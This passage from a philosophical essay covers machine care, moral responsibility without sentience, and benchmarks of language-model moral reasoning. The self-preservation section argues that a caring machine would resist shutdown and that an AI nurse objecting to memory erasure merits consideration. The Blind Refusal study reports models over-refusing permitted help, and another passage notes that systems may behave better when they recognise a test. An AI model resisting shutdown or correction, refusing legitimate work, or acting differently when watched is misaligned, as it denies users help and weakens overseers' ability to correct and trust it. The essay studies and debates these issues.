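with the weight w set at 0.5.

This example uses invented numbers to show the effect of the weight. Both agents have a set point of 10, and need is the distance from it. One agent has an energy level of 8 and its partner has 2. Sharing food lowers the agent's energy by 1 and raises its partner's by 4.

| | Before sharing | After sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Own need | 10 − 8 = 2 | 10 − 7 = 3 |
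| Partner's need | 10 − 2 = 8 | 10 − 6 = 4 |
| Total, counting own need alone | 2 | 3 |
| Total, with the partner's need weighted 0.5 | 2 + 4 = 6 | 3 + 2 = 5 |

An agent that counts only its own need keeps the food, because sharing would raise the total from 2 to 3. The coupled agent shares, because sharing lowers its total from 6 to 5. With these numbers, any weight above 0.25 is enough to make the agent share.

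Yoshida and Man modelled the simplest of their three environments on experiments by the primatologist Frans de Waal, in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One agent, the Possessor, has food and at each step either eats or passes food to its Partner, which cannot act. Each agent's energy is either high or low. High energy has a 10% chance of dropping to low at each step, and only food restores it. The run ends if either agent stays low for ten steps in a row.

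Need in this environment is about 0.05 when energy is high and 3.00 when it is low. Suppose the Possessor is high and the Partner is low. If the Possessor eats, its own need will be 0.05 at the next step. If it passes the food, it has a 10% chance of becoming low, so its expected need is about 0.35. An uncoupled Possessor should therefore eat. Coupling adds half of the Partner's need to the Possessor's own, which makes the expected total about 1.55 for eating and 0.37 for passing, so a coupled Possessor should pass.

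Yoshida and Man compared four kinds of Possessor, training each kind 20 times. The first had only its own need. The second could also observe the Partner's energy, which they call *cognitive empathy*. The third could not observe it but had the coupled need, which they call *affective empathy*. The fourth had both. The first two rarely helped, and their runs stayed short. The other two learned to keep the pair alive. The third passed food very often, whether or not the Partner needed it, while the fourth passed it mainly when the Partner's energy was low.

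Again, only coupled agents learned to help in two further environments that involved movement. In the second environment, the Possessor had to carry food along a row of five positions to a trapped Partner. In the third, both agents moved around a field, and an agent whose energy fell too low could not move until the other one fed it. Random accidents could also disable either agent.

These agents had direct access to their partner's energy level, which real animals don't have. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) removed this access in the first two environments. Each agent instead displayed an "expression", five numbers that a fixed formula produced from its energy. The Possessor learned to infer its own energy from its expressions, then applied the same method to its Partner's expressions.

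In the row of five positions, coupled Possessors that learned this way kept the pair alive for an average of 2,147 steps, or between 2,625 and 2,812 if they could also observe the Partner. Uncoupled Possessors that could observe the Partner kept the pair alive for only about 350 steps. A Partner that started at its set point and never ate would last about 333 steps, so observation alone barely helped it. Coupled Possessors also did fairly well with an untrained decoder that gave meaningless readings, averaging between 1,125 and 1,628 steps, though the results varied widely. Yoshida and Man did not expect this and have no firm explanation.

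The uncoupled Possessor that can observe its Partner resembles the psychopath as Cima and colleagues describe him, who knows what is wrong but does not care. In these simulations, coupling gives the agent something like practical competence, and observation helps it use that competence well. But the designers wrote the Partner's need into the reward, so it is unsurprising that the agents learned to reduce it. If the weight on that need were negative, the same learning method would train an agent to starve its Partner. Having a body would not prevent that, just as having a body and needs did not prevent JoJo's cruelty.

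The experiments also don't show that an agent must have needs of its own to help. All four kinds of Possessor had them, and the two uncoupled kinds still let their Partners starve. Yoshida and Man didn't test an agent that was coupled to its partner but had no needs itself. They found one use for an agent's own needs, since their Possessor learned to read its Partner's expressions by studying its own. This worked because the same formula produced both agents' expressions. A robot might signal a low battery with a blinking light, which would teach it nothing about human faces.

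Someone who could read faces perfectly might still make mistakes on a hospital ward. A patient in pain looks as if he needs another dose of an opioid, while one who has had too much may look peaceful. However much a nurse feels for her patients, she has to know that slow breathing can be a sign of overdose.

### Self-preservation and the risk of wronging a machine

A machine with needs of its own also has a reason to put itself first. In the illustration, suppose sharing raises the agent's own need by 5 instead of 1, from 2 to 7. The weighted total would rise from 6 to 9, so the agent would keep the food. With a weight of 0.5, it counts each unit of its own need as much as two units of its partner's. A robot nurse like this might leave to recharge while a patient waited.

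A machine that cared might also resist being switched off. Yoshida and Man's agents would have little reason to, because they are rewarded for reducing their needs and not for merely surviving, so an agent whose needs are met gains nothing by carrying on. That may be why the uncoupled Possessors let their Partners die even though this ended the run for both. But if Jaeger and colleagues are right that caring starts with the drive to stay alive, a designer who wanted a machine to care would have to give it that drive, and with it a motive to resist being switched off.

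Designers could give a patient's needs more weight than the robot's own, or leave out the robot's needs altogether. In the second case, the robot would still charge its battery, because it can't help anyone with a flat one, and it might sometimes object to being switched off for the same reason. But it would have no motive to protect itself when doing so helped nobody. Anyone who recommends vulnerable machines therefore has to show that vulnerability gives them something valuable that a simple concern for patients would not.

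Perhaps only a being with something at stake can really care. If having something at stake requires sentience, a machine with something at stake could suffer, and people could wrong it by neglecting or depleting it. If the machine felt nothing, people would have less reason to worry about harming it, but also less reason to believe that it cared. In the field environment, Yoshida and Man trained their agents for 20 million steps, restarting whenever one starved. Few people would feel sorry for a number in a small program, but using this method to teach compassion to a machine that really felt its needs would mean starving it repeatedly.

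## Whether an agent that feels nothing can be responsible

Suppose engineers built a nurse that noticed slow breathing, withheld the dose and explained why, but had no experiences and so felt nothing. Philosophers call a being a *zombie* if it works exactly as a person does but has no experiences. It is unclear whether anyone could fittingly blame the zombie nurse if it carelessly gave the fatal dose.

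Carissa Véliz argues in *Moral Zombies* (2021) that algorithms are not moral agents because they are not sentient. She thinks a moral agent must be autonomous (able to govern its own conduct) and responsive to moral reasons, and that both require sentience. As Semler (2025) reports in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Véliz's case depends on pleasure and pain. When people consider an action, they imagine the pleasure or pain it might cause, and this moves them to act or hold back. An algorithm cannot "feel the pull" of a reason in this way. Véliz thinks people can sympathise with kinds of pain they have never felt, but only if they have some sense of what pain and pleasure are.

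The comparison with zombies makes part of this argument harder to defend. By definition, a zombie does whatever its human double would do, so the zombie nurse would give the dose if the syringe held an antidote. If zombies are not moral agents, it cannot be because they behave worse than people. Véliz therefore needs the constitutive claim that feeling is part of moral competence. Existing algorithms make moral mistakes that people would not, but they differ from people in many ways besides sentience.

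### Semler's four capacities

Semler argues that a moral agent needs four capacities, none of which requires *phenomenal consciousness*, which means having experiences of any kind. Phenomenal consciousness is broader than sentience, because an experience such as seeing a square need not feel good or bad. Semler accepts that moral agents need *access consciousness*, which means having information available for reasoning and memory, but a zombie has that too, even though it has no experiences.

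A moral agent must be able to act on purpose. On the standard theory, people do this when their beliefs, desires and intentions cause their actions in the right way. Semler points out that these states often involve no feeling. Someone can believe that Switzerland is a country, and pack a passport because of it, without the belief feeling like anything. A teacher can also want a marker for the whiteboard without feeling the desire. Some philosophers hold that desire consists partly in pleasure at getting what one wants, but Semler replies that if satisfying a desire causes the pleasure, the pleasure is not part of the desire. Her examples are all about people who have feelings, though, so a critic could say that the teacher's unfelt wish for a marker counts as a desire only because it serves something she does feel strongly about.

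Moral agents also need moral concepts, such as wrongness, and other concepts used in moral reasoning, such as pain. A zombie would not know how pain feels, but Semler thinks it could know that people in pain want the pain to stop, how pain affects what they do, and that causing it is bad. She considers an objection from the philosopher Rodogno, who imagines a blind woman with a device that identifies the colour of whatever she touches. He thinks she cannot fully grasp the concept of red, because colours affect people's moods through the way they look. Semler answers that the woman could learn which colours calm people and why, and that she can have the concept even if she misses some connections. This answer is fairly convincing for colour but less so for pain, because how pain feels may be what makes it bad. If so, the zombie could learn the most important fact about pain only by trusting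 what other people say.

Semler's reply to Véliz is strongest on responsiveness to moral reasons. An agent with this capacity notices the morally relevant facts, treats them as reasons and would decide differently if the reasons changed. In Semler's example, a man can take a quick path home and injure a bystander, or a slower one and injure nobody. He has to notice the bystander, count the injury against the quick path and take the slower one. People sometimes do this without feeling moved to, and fear or self-interest can push them towards the wrong choice. Fischer and Ravizza's account of responsibility does not mention feeling, and the process behind the zombie nurse's actions would respond to different reasons just as her human double's would. Anyone who thinks a responsible agent must feel moved by moral reasons therefore has to reject that account or add to it.

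Semler's case is weakest on moral understanding, which means grasping why an act is right or wrong. She borrows a list of abilities from the philosopher Alison Hills. Someone who understands why another dose would be wrong can follow an explanation, give one in their own words, draw the conclusion from the reasons and do the same in similar cases. None of this obviously requires feeling, but Véliz could say that a being might have all these abilities and still not see why suffering matters. Semler replies that people understand the importance of many things they have never experienced. Someone who has never been a refugee can see why it matters that another person is one, and people can understand why it is wrong to hurt an octopus without knowing what its pain is like.

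Everyone in these examples has felt something, though. People may understand the octopus by extending their own experience of pain, which a zombie cannot do. Semler admits that no known being has moral understanding without consciousness, so her claim is partly speculative. She challenges her opponents to say what a little experience of pain would add to full knowledge of the facts about it. They could answer that it reveals that pain is bad in itself, not just something people avoid. But a patient who dies of an opioid overdose may feel no pain. The zombie nurse could explain that he wanted to live, had a family and had trusted her, and it is hard to say what having felt pain would add to her understanding of why killing him was wrong.

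Semler responds to Véliz's point about motivation by arguing that few philosophers think people always act for their own pleasure. A zombie could want other people to do well. It might even have more desires about their good than about its own, because it would not enjoy getting what it wanted for itself. Her reply works only if a being without feelings can have desires, which is the doubtful part of her argument about action.

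Semler makes it hard to name a moral reason that an unfeeling agent would be bound to miss. She doesn't refute the constitutive claim, and she accepts that her argument does not rule out theories of responsibility centred on emotion. Her argument is also about possible machines rather than current ones. In her doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025), she argues that existing AI systems have no beliefs or desires and so do not act intentionally.

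### Whether language models are the authors of what they write

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, also denies that language models are responsible, because of the way they produce text. He thinks people answer for actions that express their commitments. A man who lies has committed himself to lying, but a man who knocks someone over during an epileptic seizure has not committed himself to doing that. To have commitments, an agent must regard its actions as its own, and its thoughts must mean something to it. A thermometer has no thoughts about the temperature it shows. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer is faulty, whereas a person who wrongly thinks there is a dog in the yard is mistaken. Keshet thinks language models are like the thermometer, because they learn statistical patterns in text and people supply the meaning.

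A model picks each word partly at random, a step called *sampling*, so it can answer the same question differently each time, which may look like choosing. Keshet is right that randomness does not make a model the author of its answer, but it does not prevent authorship either. Developers can remove the randomness by always taking the most probable word, and this should not change whether the model is responsible. Keshet's conclusion therefore depends on the claim that a model's words mean nothing to the model itself.

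He relies mainly on Searle for that claim, who argued that manipulating symbols by rules is not enough for understanding. He adds that a model trained only on text learns words only through other words. He also says that developers use sampling only after training, but they use it during reinforcement learning too, when they have a model generate its own answers and reward the better ones.

Keshet also says that models would fail Fischer and Ravizza's test, because statistical correlations rather than reasons control their output. But the same process could involve both. A cell-by-cell description of the nurse's brain would not mention reasons either, and she still responds to them. To find out whether a model responds to reasons, researchers have to change the reasons and see whether its answers change appropriately. Keshet does mention one kind of behaviour that would count as evidence.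 A model may write that people ought to keep their promises, then later justify breaking them, without being able to reconcile the two. If models did this regularly, they would seem to have no commitment to promises. But people can be inconsistent too, so researchers need a way to distinguish a weak commitment from none.

### Fleig-Goldstein's test for commitment

In *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, Fleig-Goldstein (2026) proposes a test that does not depend on whether a system is conscious. He agrees with Keshet that responsibility requires commitment to norms, but he thinks experiments can detect this commitment.

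Checking only whether a system obeys a norm would not show that it is a responsible agent. People hold one another responsible for breaking norms, so a responsible agent need not always obey them. Obedience does not prove commitment either, because it may be a trained habit that fails as soon as two norms conflict. Fleig-Goldstein adopts the philosopher Akeel Bilgrami's view that someone committed to a norm must be prepared to criticise herself, or accept criticism, when she falls short, and to try to do better. A commitment therefore differs from a tendency, since someone may be likely to get hooked on social media without thinking that she ought to.

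Fleig-Goldstein also doubts that researchers will soon be able to read commitments from a model's internal states. Some have trained *probes*, programs meant to detect from the numbers inside a model whether it takes a sentence to be true. Levinstein and Herrmann (2024) showed that probes can fail on changes as simple as adding "not". Hofweber and colleagues (2024) instead treat the probability that a model will assent to a sentence as its degree of belief, but they acknowledge that this cannot account for lying. The same problem arises with people. Even if a brain scan showed that someone was thinking of a dog on a mat, it might not show whether she believed the dog was there, hoped so or dreaded it.

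Fleig-Goldstein therefore looks at how well a system copes when its own limits change. He starts with *resource-rationality*. A system's resource-rational strategy is the one that best achieves a given goal in a given environment, among those that its memory, speed and other constraints allow. A chess program that looks five moves ahead may be resource-rational even if it often loses to one that looks further. But any system counts as resource-rational if we list everything that keeps it from using a better strategy as a constraint, so we learn little from the label alone.

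A system has *meta-reflection* if it stays resource-rational when its constraints change, switching strategy where necessary. The chess program would lack meta-reflection if it could suddenly look fifty moves ahead but kept using rules of thumb suited to looking five ahead. Meta-reflection is *unbounded* if the system stays resource-rational under any change in its constraints, and *bounded* if it does so under only some.

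As an example with invented numbers, suppose a robot on the ward has promised to visit six patients at particular times. It has 12 units of memory. A full note of a promise uses 2 units and guarantees that the robot will keep the promise. A short note uses 1 unit and gives the robot a 90% chance of keeping it. The robot forgets any promise it has not noted. The table shows how many promises it can expect to keep.

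| Memory | Full notes only | Short notes only |
|---|---|---|
| 12 units | 6 | 5.4 |
| 6 units | 3 | 5.4 |

The robot should start with full notes and switch to short ones if a fault destroys half its memory. After the fault, it can expect to keep 5.4 promises with short notes, down from 6 before, but only three with full notes. Mixing the two would also be worse than using only short notes, because each full note would add 1 to the expected total but displace two short notes worth 1.8 together. A robot with meta-reflection makes the switch, and goes back to full notes if engineers restore its memory. The drop from 6 to 5.4 does not count against it, because no available strategy would do better.

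Fleig-Goldstein argues that meta-reflection is sufficient for commitment because being committed to something means pursuing it despite setbacks and doing better when one can. He argues it is also necessary, since an agent that gives up as soon as things get difficult has at most "a flimsy aspiration". He accepts that a toaster would have a weak commitment to toasting if it fetched its own bread and ordered more when the bread ran out, though it would not be a responsible agent.

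On this account, one commitment is stronger than another if it gives way in only some of the circumstances that defeat the other. A vegan who eats meat only when starving is more committed than one who also eats it to avoid offending a host. The test cannot rank someone who gives in only to hunger against someone who gives in only to politeness, but it can distinguish weakness of will from a norm with an exception. Suppose two vegans on a desert island both eat meat, but only one thinks it is wrong. A drug that strengthened their willpower might stop her, but it would not change the behaviour of the other, who thinks that starving people may eat meat.

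Whether others should blame an agent for a failure depends on the constraint that caused it. A driver who misses a speed sign because another car is passing dangerously has an excuse. If he misses it because he is upset about work, he deserves a ticket, though he remains a competent driver. If he repeatedly drives drunk, he should lose his licence. Fleig-Goldstein thinks the difference between these cases depends largely on whether the agent could reasonably overcome the constraint. The robot would have an excuse for forgetting a promise just after the memory fault. If it kept making the same mistake after many corrections, the hospital should stop relying on it.

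A man with a failing memory poses a problem for the claim that meta-reflection is necessary for commitment. He may care deeply about his promises but never find the best way to cope with forgetting. Fleig-Goldstein can reply that the man's poor planning is another constraint and that his commitment is bounded. But if coping well with some changes is enough, the requirement is easy to meet, as the toaster example shows.

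### A manipulator who accepts no criticism

The claim that meta-reflection is sufficient has a more serious problem. A con man might keep small promises to win people's trust before he robs them. After losing half his memory, he switches to short notes, just as the robot should. He thanks a woman who reminds him of a forgotten promise and improves his system, but when she tells him it is wrong to rob people who trust him, he works out how to look sorry.

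Fleig-Goldstein discusses a similar case, in which someone recycles only to seem virtuous. He thinks this person has a real but bounded commitment to recycling, which serves a stronger commitment to deceiving people. By the same reasoning, the con man is committed to keeping promises until breaking one benefits him. But this isn't enough to meet Bilgrami's condition, because the con man uses criticism to improve his methods and never accepts that he has done anything wrong.

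Fleig-Goldstein answers a related objection about apologies by saying that a sincere apology depends on wider commitments, such as a commitment to honesty. He adds that an agent needs meta-reflection to recognise its errors as errors. He may be right, but the con man has plenty of meta-reflection and uses it to hide that he has no commitment to honesty. An agent can therefore pass the test for promise-keeping without being committed, in Bilgrami's sense, to keeping promises.

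Fleig-Goldstein's account also has a strange implication about blame. Agents are accountable for breaking a norm only if they have some commitment to it, so if the con man has no commitment to honesty, he is incompetent rather than blameworthy when he lies. Fleig-Goldstein accepts a similar result, since he denies that anyone can be both competent and beyond reform. Wolf also excused JoJo, the dictator's son, but she did so because his upbringing had left him unable to see what was wrong with cruelty. The con man may know exactly why fraud is wrong, and most people would blame him more for that. Responsibility seems to depend more on the ability to follow a norm than on commitment to it, and an agent can have the ability without the commitment. Meta-reflection is a useful measure of how persistently an agent pursues a goal, but the robot and the con man could score equally well on it.

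### Artificial persons

The con man would do worse on a test that Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) describe in *Artificial Persons*. They ask whether an AI system without sentience could be a person in the philosopher John Rawls's political sense. Rawls thought that full members of a society need two *moral powers*. One is a sense of justice, the capacity to understand fair principles of cooperation, apply them and act from them. The other is the capacity to form, revise and pursue a conception of the good, an idea of what makes life worthwhile.

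Howells-Whitaker and Lazar see no special difficulty in an agent that feels nothing understanding and applying principles of justice, since neither seems to involve feeling. A sense of justice also requires acting *from* those principles, which is more than behaving in ways that happen to agree with them. They argue that this means following a principle reliably, even when breaking it would benefit the agent, though it might seem to depend on a felt motive. On their reading, Rawls drew the distinction because he was worried about citizens who cooperate only while it suits them. Such citizens threaten a just society because their cooperation is fragile, whatever they feel.

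Researchers could test this by putting a system in the majority in some simulated political decisions and in the minority in others, to see whether it kept to fair terms in both. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar acknowledge that a system might recognise a test and behave better than usual. But they think it unfair to demand certainty about a machine's motives when, as Kant thought, people cannot be certain of their own. They conclude that nothing conceptual prevents a non-sentient system from having a sense of justice. However, they do not believe current systems have either moral power, and they expect developers would have to design for both deliberately.

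This test is better than meta-reflection at exposing the con man, because it varies what he stands to gain from cheating. Rawls meant his conception of the person to be acceptable to citizens who disagree about philosophy, including the nature of minds. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that requiring sentience would build one of these disputed views into the conception. This is a good argument about who should count as a citizen, but it cannot show that feeling is no part of moral competence, because Rawls deliberately left that question open.

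### What others could demand of an unfeeling agent and what they would owe it

Suppose the zombie nurse had every capacity on Semler's list, passed both tests and then gave a fatal dose through carelessness. The patient's family could demand an explanation, an admission of wrongdoing and a change in conduct. The nurse could provide all three, and compensation if it had any money, but it could not feel remorse. Blame could still be fitting if it is part of an exchange of criticism and justification, as Wallace thinks, because the nurse could take part in that exchange. But if blaming someone means demanding that they feel guilty, nobody could fittingly blame the nurse.

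Semler's thesis allows for a position in between, because she distinguishes agents whose actions can be morally wrong from agents whom others can also hold responsible. Someone who thinks that blame requires guilt could still say that the nurse acted wrongly, though it would make no sense to say this about a faulty pump. Responses such as praising the nurse to make it happy or punishing it to make it suffer would be pointless, but the hospital could still have good reason to stop it giving drugs. Semler also thinks that a lack of consciousness could disqualify a moral agent from certain roles. For example, a hospital might want someone capable of sympathy to break the news to the family.

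It is harder to say what anyone would owe the nurse. A *moral patient* is a being that matters morally for its own sake, and philosophers have traditionally assumed that every moral agent is one. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, think that moral patients must be conscious, so a future machine might be a moral agent without being a patient. The nurse would then have duties to people who had none to it.

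Howells-Whitaker and Lazar disagree. If the nurse had a conception of the good, it would have aims of its own that people could help or frustrate, and they would owe it a justification for how they treated it. A critic could reply that a chess program aims to win, yet nobody wrongs it by switching it off mid-game. But a chess program cannot ask whether winning is worthwhile or decide to pursue something else. If the nurse could do both, and objected to the hospital's plan to erase its memory, the hospital would have at least some reason to consider the objection.

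That would not necessarily give the nurse the same rights as a human. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar consider adding a sentience requirement to Rawls's conception, abandoning the conception, which Lazar once favoured, or giving artificial persons the same rights as people. They tentatively prefer to recognise artificial persons but rethink what such persons and humans would owe one another. Equal voting rights, for instance, would be hard to defend if the hospital could make a thousand copies of the nurse before an election.

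An agent with duties and no claims would suit the hospital that owned it, which could demand honest and careful work day and night and owe it nothing. The hospital might also be tempted to blame the nurse for the patient's death to protect itself. Keshet would leave responsibility with the people and institutions that design, deploy and use such systems. Even if he is wrong about what machines could become, the hospital would still have to answer for choosing to put the nurse on the ward.

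## How well language models recognise and act on moral reasons

Most tests of how well language models recognise and act on moral reasons give them a short written case in which somebody has already selected the facts. Models do well on these cases, but they do less well when they have to decide what to do about an unjust rule or work out an unstated one.

### Written cases

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, also object to tests that check only verdicts. They point out that a program could predict people's answers to maths questions perfectly and still be bad at maths, because it would copy people's mistakes. So for each of 12 published cases, they asked each model to pick out the morally relevant features, weigh them, explain why each one mattered, reach an overall judgement and list what other information it would need.

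Six models took part, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and members of the public answered the same questions. Then 590 other people compared pairs of answers without knowing who or what had written them, and chose the better one on each of the five tasks. From these choices the researchers estimated a score β for each model, with the human answers set at 0. The chance that a rater preferred the model's answer to the human one is

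P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β)).

GPT-4o scored 0.33 for picking out relevant features, which means raters preferred its answer about 58% of the time. It did significantly better than the human answers on four of the five tasks, and no model did significantly worse than them on any task. These results are more impressive because the researchers had selected the best of four to six human answers to each case. But the published cases may have been in the models' training data, and Lazar, who worked on the study, acknowledges that length and style often sway raters.

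In a second experiment, the researchers wrote new cases and buried the relevant features among irrelevant details. Several models now did significantly worse than people at finding them. This seems to support Jaeger's view that algorithms cannot work out what is relevant, but the result did not hold up in a larger test. Lazar's group generated 1,000 cases and added distractions, such as irrelevant details or the transcript of an unrelated chat. Capable models picked out largely the same features with and without the distractions, while a very small model did badly.

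Lazar thinks that models may have more or less mastered this skill for written cases, though he allows that the test may be too easy. Another limitation is that the test only compares the features a model lists with and without distraction, so a model that overlooked the patient's breathing both times would appear perfectly reliable.

A model can also identify the same features of a case and still change its verdict. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) cites an experiment by Shaw and colleagues in which irrelevant emotional context shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in cases with little ambiguity. It also cites a 2025 PNAS paper by Cheung, Maier and Lieder, which reports that models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decisions. An agent that responds to reasons should not change its judgement when only the irrelevant emotional context changes.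 People's judgements often shift in this way too, but if the biases are amplified, models' judgements shift more.

### Why one benchmark gave both 70% and 89%

*MoReBench* (2025) is a much larger test of moral reasoning. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote over 23,000 criteria for judging answers to its 1,000 moral dilemmas. The model must advise a person in some dilemmas and say what an AI agent should do in others. Each criterion has a weight from −3, for something that would ruin an answer, to +3, for something essential. Another language model checks whether an answer meets each criterion.

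Suppose the nurse's case had three criteria. An answer should mention the slow breathing (+3) and the purpose of the ward's rule (+2), and should not recommend giving the dose anyway (−3). An answer that mentioned the breathing, omitted the rule's purpose and recommended withholding the dose would satisfy criteria worth 6 of the 8 points, or 75%.

According to Lazar, the best models scored around 60–70%. *MoReBench* also reports that the working notes models write before they answer satisfied, on average, 81% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, but only 48% of those about weighing conflicting considerations. The 81% figure is only partly reassuring, because a model can avoid giving harmful advice by giving hardly any advice. In one typical example, Claude Opus 4.1 noted that it should provide a balanced analysis but proposed no concrete steps. Models' scores barely correlated with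 their results in mathematics, programming or general knowledge.

Zhu and Lazar thought these scores made the models look worse than they were, because the philosophers and the models had done different tasks. The philosophers had listed points that a good answer should cover, while the models had written answers. Zhu and Lazar therefore asked models to list criteria too, and used the benchmark's automatic judge to check how many of the philosophers' points appeared in the models' lists. The table shows results for 100 dilemmas, with points weighted by importance.

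| Model | Philosophers' points in the model's list | Score for the model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (a small model) | 86.2% | 53.5% |

Part of the difference comes from the task. A list should include everything that might matter, but someone answering a question normally builds an argument from the most important considerations. A nurse explaining her decision would talk about breathing and overdose and might never mention the hospital's legal liability, though she would include it if asked for a complete list.

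The rest comes from how the philosophers worded their criteria. They were instructed to write criteria that most good answers would meet, but Zhu and Lazar found that 44% were too specific. Some required an answer to make two points, or to make one point in a particular way. Zhu and Lazar had GPT-5.4 propose more general versions, which Gemini 3.1 Pro then checked. The average score of 13 models rose from 70.9% to 89.3%, almost entirely because of the rewritten criteria.

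These results show that models know most of the considerations philosophers would raise, but they are weaker evidence of good judgement. Loosening the criteria in any way would raise scores, and a philosopher who required an answer to deal with a problem "honestly" may have wanted honesty itself. The small Llama model also wrote better lists than Gemini 2.5 Pro, despite giving much worse answers. So either a small model is nearly as good at moral reasoning as the best ones, or writing lists tests little more than knowing which considerations tend to come up. Someone on the ward could list every consideration and still give the fatal dose. Zhu and Lazar accept that their method doesn't properly test whether a model's recommendation follows from its reasons.

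They also say that a score of 60% is hard to interpret without knowing how people would do on the same task. *MoReBench* offers a partial comparison, since two groups of experts wrote high-quality answers to 30 of the dilemmas and averaged 0.53 and 0.55. However, the paper describes a scale from 0 to 100 but prints a formula that runs from −1 to 1. On the 0 to 100 scale, the experts met just over half of the weighted criteria, which would put them below the models. On the −1 to 1 scale, they met about three quarters, which would put them slightly above most of the models.

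### Deciding what to do in a video

Robots and cameras do not receive a written summary of their situation. In *NORA*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on short first-person videos of everyday life, such as someone mowing a lawn. An earlier video test asked models to choose from a list of actions, but the answers marked correct were sometimes poor. For the mowing video, the answer marked correct was about clearing up afterwards and ignored the immediate need for safety.

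In *NORA*, a model has to propose actions itself. It must also name the visible facts, say what reasons those facts give and connect each reason to an action. Annotators did the same for 190 clips, taking 30 to 45 minutes over each. The benchmark compares the model's actions, its facts and the connections between them with the annotators', and combines the three scores as

R = (actions × facts × connections)^(1/3).

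This formula penalises a model that is very weak on one part. With invented scores of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2, R is about 0.5, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.6.

Models often proposed sensible actions and noticed relevant facts. They were worse at finding the full range of reasonable actions, and at connecting an action with the facts and reasons that supported it. Even GPT-5.4, following the same kind of instructions as the annotators, scored only about 0.55 against their annotations. But a low score doesn't prove poor judgement, because Li and colleagues have no human score for comparison and people also disagree. Two annotators who worked independently on the same 20 clips had an agreement of 0.91 for reasons but only 0.61 for their final choice of action.

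The benchmark also penalises bad reasons fairly lightly. When Li and colleagues replaced the reasons in the annotators' own answers with wrong ones, the overall score was still 0.83. A model could therefore get a high overall score while often being right by luck, so the separate score for connections is a better measure of whether it understands why an action is reasonable.

### Rules that do not deserve obedience

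The nurse had to recognise that a rule did not apply. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) examined whether models can do something similar. They generated 1,290 requests for help getting round a rule. Some involved a sound rule, which a good adviser would refuse to help break. In the others, the authority had no right to impose the rule, the rule was unjust or absurd, someone was applying it unfairly, or the user had a good reason to break it. One user, for example, is a journalist facing censorship by an authoritarian government. The researchers used automatic checks to discard cases in which a reasonable person could defend the rule, or breaking it would involve a separate wrong such as forgery.

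Eighteen model versions from seven families refused 75.4% of requests for help breaking rules that did not deserve obedience, even when the information could not have helped anyone do something dangerous. Yet 57.5% of their responses engaged with the reasons against the rule. Models can therefore often recognise what is wrong with a rule and still refuse to help someone break it.

Lazar reports large differences between companies' models. The GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate whether or not the rule was sound. xAI's Grok was about as undiscriminating, but it helped with many requests that it should have refused. Claude and Gemini were better at telling the cases apart, though they also refused too often. Lazar blames companies' safety training and thinks the models are capable of better.

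The refusals could instead reflect a judgement about evidence. A model has only the user's account, which may be false or incomplete, and it cannot ring the landlord or look at the contract. A cautious adviser might agree that a rule sounds unjust but decline to help because they have heard from only one person. If the models refused for this reason, they misjudged how much caution the situation required, which is a failure of analytical competence rather than a failure to act on a judgement already made. The experiment cannot fully separate these explanations, partly because nobody has tested how often people would help with the same requests. But caution is a poor explanation of the GPT models' behaviour, because if they were weighing the evidence against a rule, they should have refused much less often when that evidence was strong.

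### Rules that nobody has stated

In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use "normative competence" more narrowly than Lazar does, to mean the ability to work out what a community expects and adjust to it. A nurse starting on a new ward needs this ability to pick up rules that nobody tells her, such as where visitors may sit or who speaks first at handover. They built a simulated world of cafés, shops and other places on a grid. A newcomer has tasks to complete, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving, while five to nine other agents go about their own business. Each run has a hidden rule, for example that nobody may leave by a certain door. Any agent can break the rule, but a red cross then appears on that agent for everyone to see.

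The 50 rules are arbitrary so that a model can't get them right by remembering what people usually do. The newcomer spends 200 steps in the community and writes down what it believes the rule is. It then has to complete new tasks using only its final belief. Joint success means that it completes the whole task without breaking the rule.

| Agent | Task success | Joint success, familiar layout | Joint success, new layout |
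|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.7% | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.3% | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.3% | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the rule | 99.7% | 90.7% | 88.7% |

Opus 5 nearly always completed its task but broke the rule in many of the runs. GPT-5.6 Sol's result when the researchers told it the rule indicates that its main difficulty was working out the rule, not following it. People can do better, with a joint success rate of 88% based on the best human performance on each of 25 rules, although the average for all participants would presumably be lower.

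The models' beliefs improved most after they were punished for breaking the rule themselves, less after they saw someone else punished, and hardly at all after they watched others behave acceptably. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents must keep their distance from members of other groups. It saw 173 moves that broke this imaginary rule without any punishment, but gave up the belief only when it received a penalty itself. Human participants said they relied mainly on watching others, or on both observation and their own experience. The girl in the example of Cushman's theory also learned from her own punishments, but she acquired an aversion, whereas the model had a belief it could have checked against what it saw.

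An agent might also succeed by copying everyone else, without working out the rule. To check for this, Li and colleagues took the eight rules on which GPT-5.6 Sol had scored perfectly and gave all the other agents an unrelated habit that nobody enforced. The model still scored perfectly on six of the eight, and never mistook the habit for the rule. This is good evidence that it was not just copying, but only for one model and the rules that were easiest for it.

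*Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) came to the opposite conclusion. In the experiment, a newcomer tries to join a group of agents that discuss exam questions. The group has an arbitrary language rule, such as replacing "because" with the made-up word "brimble", and answers "No response" to anyone who breaks it. The newcomer, a small model called Gemma-3 4B, mostly failed to learn the rule when given only a record of earlier discussions. It did much better when a second program, sometimes running a more powerful model, studied the group's messages and edited the newcomer's own.

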